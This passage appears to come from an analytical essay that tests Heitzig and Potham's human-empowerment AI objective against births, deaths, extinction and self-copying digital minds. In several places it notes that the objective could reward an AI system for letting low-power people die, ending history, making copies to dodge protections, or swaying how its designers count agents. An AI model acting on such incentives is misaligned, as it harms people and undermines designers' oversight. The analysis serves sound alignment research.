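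Heitzig and Potham suggest that their way of choosing actions discourages disempowerment even in the far future. The AI system takes each action with a probability that rises with its score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring action, which guards against errors in the measure. They point out that delaying everything equally leaves these probabilities unchanged.

However, this does not hold if people have ordinary, limited power in the meantime. Suppose the AI system must choose between two plans for one person with 1 bit a year. One plan keeps that bit for good, and the other permanently removes it from some date onwards. With a discount of 0.99 a year, ξ, η and ρ at 1, and the degree of maximisation set to 5, as in the 2025 test, the probabilities are:

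| When the person loses the bit | Probability of choosing the plan that removes it |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 3% |
| After 100 years | 17% |
| After 1,000 years | 50% |

At a distance of a thousand years, the choice is almost random. Making the AI system maximise more strictly would help, but would also make mistakes in the measure more dangerous.

### Other people's power and the world model

Heitzig and Potham say they have not studied people's ability to affect one another's power. If the model predicts that Nina will always lend Paul the bicycle, his rides count fully toward his power, even though she could stop lending it at any time. Schmidt would count that dependence as a loss of freedom. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest that P could also include what groups can achieve together, which comes close to Cohen's idea of collective freedom. Designers would then have to decide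 which groups count, a question Schmidt raises.

Every number in the objective also depends on the AI system's world model, including its predictions of what people would do. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking". For example, a system that overestimates how well people can find their way round a new building may calculate that closing the old entrance would not reduce their power.

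Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an AI system that maximises individual power also maximises a lower bound on how much its interaction with a person reveals about that person's goal. Empowerment lacks this guarantee. However, the guarantee applies to the system's model of the person, and would extend to the actual person only if the model's error were bounded. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that individual power is a safe objective on its own.

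The August 2026 paper contains proofs and small worked examples but no experiments. Heitzig and Potham promise a companion paper on estimating the measures at scale and testing the approach, but it does not seem to have appeared yet. They also call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach and for tests with real people in large environments.

The 2025 version included a test in a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. In all five training runs, the AI system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing the goal. But the test had only one person, so P was ξ times that person's power, and the result provides no evidence about how the objective would divide power among several people.

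## How that objective scores births, deaths and copied minds

Real populations also gain and lose members. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* addresses this in one sentence, which says that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are likely to cause problems "in very large contexts". In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had said only that such problems might arise. Yet their formula for aggregate power ranks populations of different sizes, and its rankings are strange with as few as five people. The results below on births, deaths, endings and repairs come from applying Heitzig and Potham's formulas to cases they do not discuss, so the results should not be read as their claims.

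### Births and deaths among five people

With ξ = 1, a person who can attain any of n goals with certainty adds 1/n to a sum, and aggregate power P rises as that sum falls. If four people each have eight such options (3 bits), the sum is ½ and P is 1.

| What happens to the four people | Sum of 1/n | P |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| A fifth person is born with 3 bits | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| A fifth person is born with 10 bits | 0.501 | 0.997 |
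| One person dies and leaves the list | 0.375 | 1.42 |
| One person dies and stays on the list at 0 bits | 1.375 | −0.46 |

Adding the fifth person lowers P even if that person has 1,024 options, far more than anyone else, and nobody else loses anything. In the island example, by contrast, the score under the average rule fell because the child had less than everyone else.

This follows from disempowerment focus, under which a newcomer with unlimited power leaves P unchanged. Since P rises whenever anyone gains power, a newcomer with limited power must lower it. Heitzig and Potham adopted disempowerment focus for a different reason, to stop the most powerful people from counting for much. They describe P as something like "negative aggregate disempowerment", and having no people guarantees that there is no disempowerment.

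They also suggest using their measure to limit what an AI system may do when helping someone. The system could take an action only if it did not expect aggregate power to fall below its present level in the long run. If the list contains only living people and the population doubles, everyone needs twice as many options to keep P where it was, whereas Solow's standard required only that each person have as much as before.

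### Who is on the list

If the fifth person was already on the list before birth, with 0 bits, the sum is 1.5 and P is −0.58. When that person is born with 3 bits, P rises to 0.68, whereas the same birth lowers P if the child joins the list only at birth. Deaths work the same way, as the last two rows of the table show. An AI system that dropped the dead from its list would have a reason to let people die, especially those with the fewest options.

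In the formula, the set of humans is written without reference to time. Read literally, this means one list of people for the whole modelled future, which makes deaths bad and births good. This is probably the more charitable reading, since Heitzig and Potham expect their AI system to protect people from harm. But the list would have to include everyone who might be born in any future the system considers, most of whom will never be born.

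Those extra names can make the AI system almost indifferent to harming people who exist. Suppose it must choose between leaving the four people alone and taking away all but one of one person's options. With η and ρ at 1 and the degree of maximisation at 5, it picks the harmful action 0.6 per cent of the time. If the list also includes 1,000 possible people who will never be born, the sums for both actions grow by 1,000, which makes the relative difference between them tiny. The system then picks the harmful action 49.9 per cent of the time.

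Using a list of everyone alive today avoids that problem and still counts their deaths as losses. But it ignores anyone born later, so it suits a decision about next week better than one about the next century.

Zero bits is also only the minimum score for the dead, because the formula measures how likely a goal is to come about, whether or not the person does anything to cause it. For example, a dead gardener's listed goals might include the orchard being in blossom, which is certain to happen next year. With a discount of 0.9 a year and ζ = 2, she has about 0.86 bits of power. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that the dead can benefit when others carry out their wishes. The formula would go further and credit the gardener with every goal on her list, including ones she never had.

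The alternative order of aggregation, which calculates each person's lifetime power first, also has a problem with death. If the years after death are left out, a longer life scores lower. Without discounting and with η and ρ at 1, someone with 3 bits every year scores −2.3 over forty years and −3.3 over eighty. If the years after death count as 0 bits, a longer life scores higher. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the weights on a person's future years could reflect life expectancy, but that would not settle what value to give the years after death.

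### When an ending scores better than a future

Because longer futures get lower scores, the objective may favour ending history, depending on what the model records at the end. If everyone in a population has the same number of options, ξ, η and ρ are all 1, and the discount is 0.99 a step, the total penalty for an endless future is 100 times the penalty for one step.

| What the model records after an ending | When continuing scores higher |
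|---|---|
| Nothing | Never |
| One final step with everyone at 0 bits | When each person has more than 100 options (about 6.6 bits) |
| Everyone at 0 bits in every later step | Whenever each person has more than one option |

The middle row is closest to Heitzig and Potham's set-up. In their model, every history ends in a terminal state, which counts once. People in that state can attain only goals that are already met, so a person who has one goal met there has exactly 0 bits. The threshold of 100 options is the same whether history would otherwise last ten more steps or ten thousand, because the longer history also has a final step.

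Making the AI system more patient raises the number of options people need for continuing to be worthwhile. With a discount of 0.999, they would need more than 1,000 each. Shorter time steps also raise the threshold. If 0.99 is the yearly discount but the model moves forward a day at a time, people need about 36,000 options each, because the final state now counts as only one day at 0 bits. Stronger inequality aversion lowers the threshold. With ξ = 3 and the original discount, five options each are enough.

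Designers could avoid the problem by recording 0 bits for everyone at every step after an ending, as in the last row. This requires a list that still includes the dead.

### Two possible repairs

One could divide the sum by the number of people before taking the logarithm. The four people then score 3, and adding a fifth person with 3 bits leaves the score unchanged. Adding a fifth person with 10 bits instead raises it to 3.3, so a birth no longer always lowers the score. This averaged form also keeps some of the original's convenient properties. Multiplying every capability by the same factor still leaves rankings unchanged, and one person's total power is still the sum of their power in separate parts of life.

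But the score still rises when someone with less than average power dies and is removed from the list. If three people have 3 bits each and a fourth has 1, the score is 2.2, and it rises to 3 when the fourth dies. The averaged form is also undefined for an empty list, so it can't be used to compare extinction with any other outcome.

The other repair is a critical level, and it is already hidden in Heitzig and Potham's proof. Before they apply disempowerment focus, each person's term can include a constant. The constant makes no difference while the number of people stays the same, and disempowerment focus then sets it to zero. Choosing another value gives

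value = Σ (2<sup>−ξc</sup> − 2<sup>−ξI</sup>),

where c is the critical level in bits. With ξ = 1 and c = 2, a person with 3 bits adds ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛, so the birth of such a person is a gain and their death a loss. Someone with 1 bit subtracts ¼, so the death of a person below the critical level still counts as an improvement.

This objective also leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Nobody can add more than ¼ to the total, however powerful they become, so four people with unlimited power add up to 1, while nine people with eight options each add up to 1.125.

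The critical-level form satisfies fewer of the original axioms than the averaged form. Its total can be negative, so it no longer has a logarithm that adds across the parts of a life. Delays can also reverse a ranking. Five people with 3 bits each score higher than four such people, but if every capability halves and ζ = 2, everyone drops to 1 bit and the four score higher.

Both repairs violate disempowerment focus because they count adding a newcomer with unlimited power as a gain. Any repair also violates it if adding some newcomer with limited power doesn't lower the score and giving that newcomer more power always raises it.

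The island's 1,024 plots show how far apart the forms are. With ξ = 1, equal shares and at least one settler, they favour these populations:

| Form | Best number of settlers | Plots each |
|---|---|---|
| Summed, living settlers only | 1 | 1,024 |
| Averaged, living settlers only | 1 | 1,024 |
| Critical level of 5 bits | 16 | 64 |
| Critical level of 1 bit | 256 | 4 |
| Summed, fixed list of 1,024 possible settlers | 512 | 2 |

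The fixed list favours a crowded island because each name left at 0 bits lowers the score as much as two settlers with two plots each. Lengthening the list does not change the best number of settlers, but it weakens a softly maximising AI system's preference for reaching that number.

### Minds that can copy themselves

An island population takes generations to grow from one settler to hundreds, but software can multiply much faster. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), the draft of a chapter published in 2021, considers AI systems whose interests matter in their own right. If hardware is available, such a mind can copy itself exactly, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one human lifetime. The copies might also need little energy. In one of the paper's illustrations, the energy that sustains a human for a month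 sustains ten digital minds for a year.

Shulman and Bostrom apply this to a universal basic income. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans do, and can multiply freely, an equal payment must eventually fall below what a human needs to live. Spending the money where it does the most good would not help the humans either, because it would go to the minds with the lowest living costs.

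A small example shows how soon this could happen. Suppose a fund pays out 100,000 units a year, divided equally among 1,000 humans and any digital minds. A human needs 10 units a year to live and a digital mind needs 0.1. If there is one digital mind at first and the number doubles every week, a human's share is too small to live on after 14 weeks, and a digital mind's share is too small after 20. The copies might earn enough to enlarge the fund, but it would have to keep doubling as fast as they did, and limits on land, energy and materials would eventually prevent that.

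So free copying and a guaranteed equal share cannot both last. Bostrom and Shulman note that a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". Shulman and Bostrom argue that we would accept such limits for humans if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. Parents might have to post a bond to cover a child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. Someone who copied themselves might have to share one vote with the copies.

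Heitzig and Potham's objective covers only humans. Unless the designers add copied minds to the list of those it counts, such minds would affect the score only through what they do for people or take from them. If they are added and everyone shares a fixed stock of options equally, each doubling of the population lowers the summed score by two bits, one because shares halve and one because the list doubles. The averaged score falls by only one bit, so both forms discourage copying that uses up a shared stock.

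The averaged form fails when copies come with their own hardware. If there are again four humans with 3 bits each, adding 96 copies of a 10-bit digital mind raises the averaged score from 3 to 7.4, although no human has gained anything. If the AI system also reduces one of the humans to 0 bits, the score is still 6.1. The averaged form strongly protects a person's last bit only while the number of people is fixed, so the system can get around this protection by making copies. The summed form does not have this fault, because added copies can only lower its score.

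Shulman and Bostrom also expect commercial pressure to delete older minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. They think early deletion could be a serious loss for a mind that might have lived much longer. Neither the summed nor the averaged form counts that loss if deleted minds leave the list and their replacements have equal power. If deleted minds stay on the list at 0 bits, replacing the mind on one machine every week adds 52 zero-bit entries in a year.

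Another way to score copies, based on the proposal to share one vote, is to give an original and all its duplicates a single place on the list, which would contribute the average of their terms. Making 96 copies would then count no more than making one, and a mind could not increase its claim on resources by duplicating itself. This would break the anonymity axiom, because a mind's weight would depend on its ancestry. Someone would also have to decide whether a copy that has learned and changed for ten years has become a separate individual.

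### What to count as one mind

The number of digital minds could soon be large enough for these choices to matter. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) defines them by observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, and does not claim that they are conscious. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, although his 95 per cent range covers several orders of magnitude.

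The estimate depends on what counts as one mind. If one model on one group of chips holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, Shiller counts a hundred minds, because he counts the roles that users interact with. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses other candidates, drawn largely from the philosopher David Chalmers. One is the model itself, the abstract function that its architecture and weights define. Another is the physical instance running on particular hardware, but several machines may contribute to one conversation, and one machine may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers also considers virtual instances and threads.

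Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. If the swarm is added to the list with the four humans, at 3 bits an entry, counting it as one agent lowers P from 1 to 0.68, while counting it as eighteen lowers P to −1.46. An AI system that could influence how its designers count would gain more than two bits by having them treat the swarm as one agent, without changing what anybody can do.

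Arbel and colleagues propose using the law to draw the boundaries. AI agents would act through a new kind of corporation, owned by humans and run by AI systems, and each corporation would hold its own money and computing power. Agents would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, so each corporation should come to behave like a single actor. Arbel and colleagues designed this scheme to assign legal responsibility, and it does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. If it were used to decide whose freedom counts, owners could exploit it by setting up more corporations, each of which would be counted.

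Whether a mind counts, and how much, can also depend on what it is like. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey by Caviola and Saad, asked only about minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, partly to avoid disputes over vast numbers of minds with very little of that capacity. In some of his analyses, Shiller weights minds by their traits. He scores each of five traits from 1 to 3, adds up the scores, and squares the total, so a mind with a total of 10 counts about twice as much as one with 7.

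If designers used that scale to weight the terms in Heitzig and Potham's sum, a mind could lower P by developing. Raising a digital mind's total from 7 to 10 while leaving it with the same eight options would double its weight, and so double its term in the sum. The mind would then need about sixteen options to keep P unchanged.
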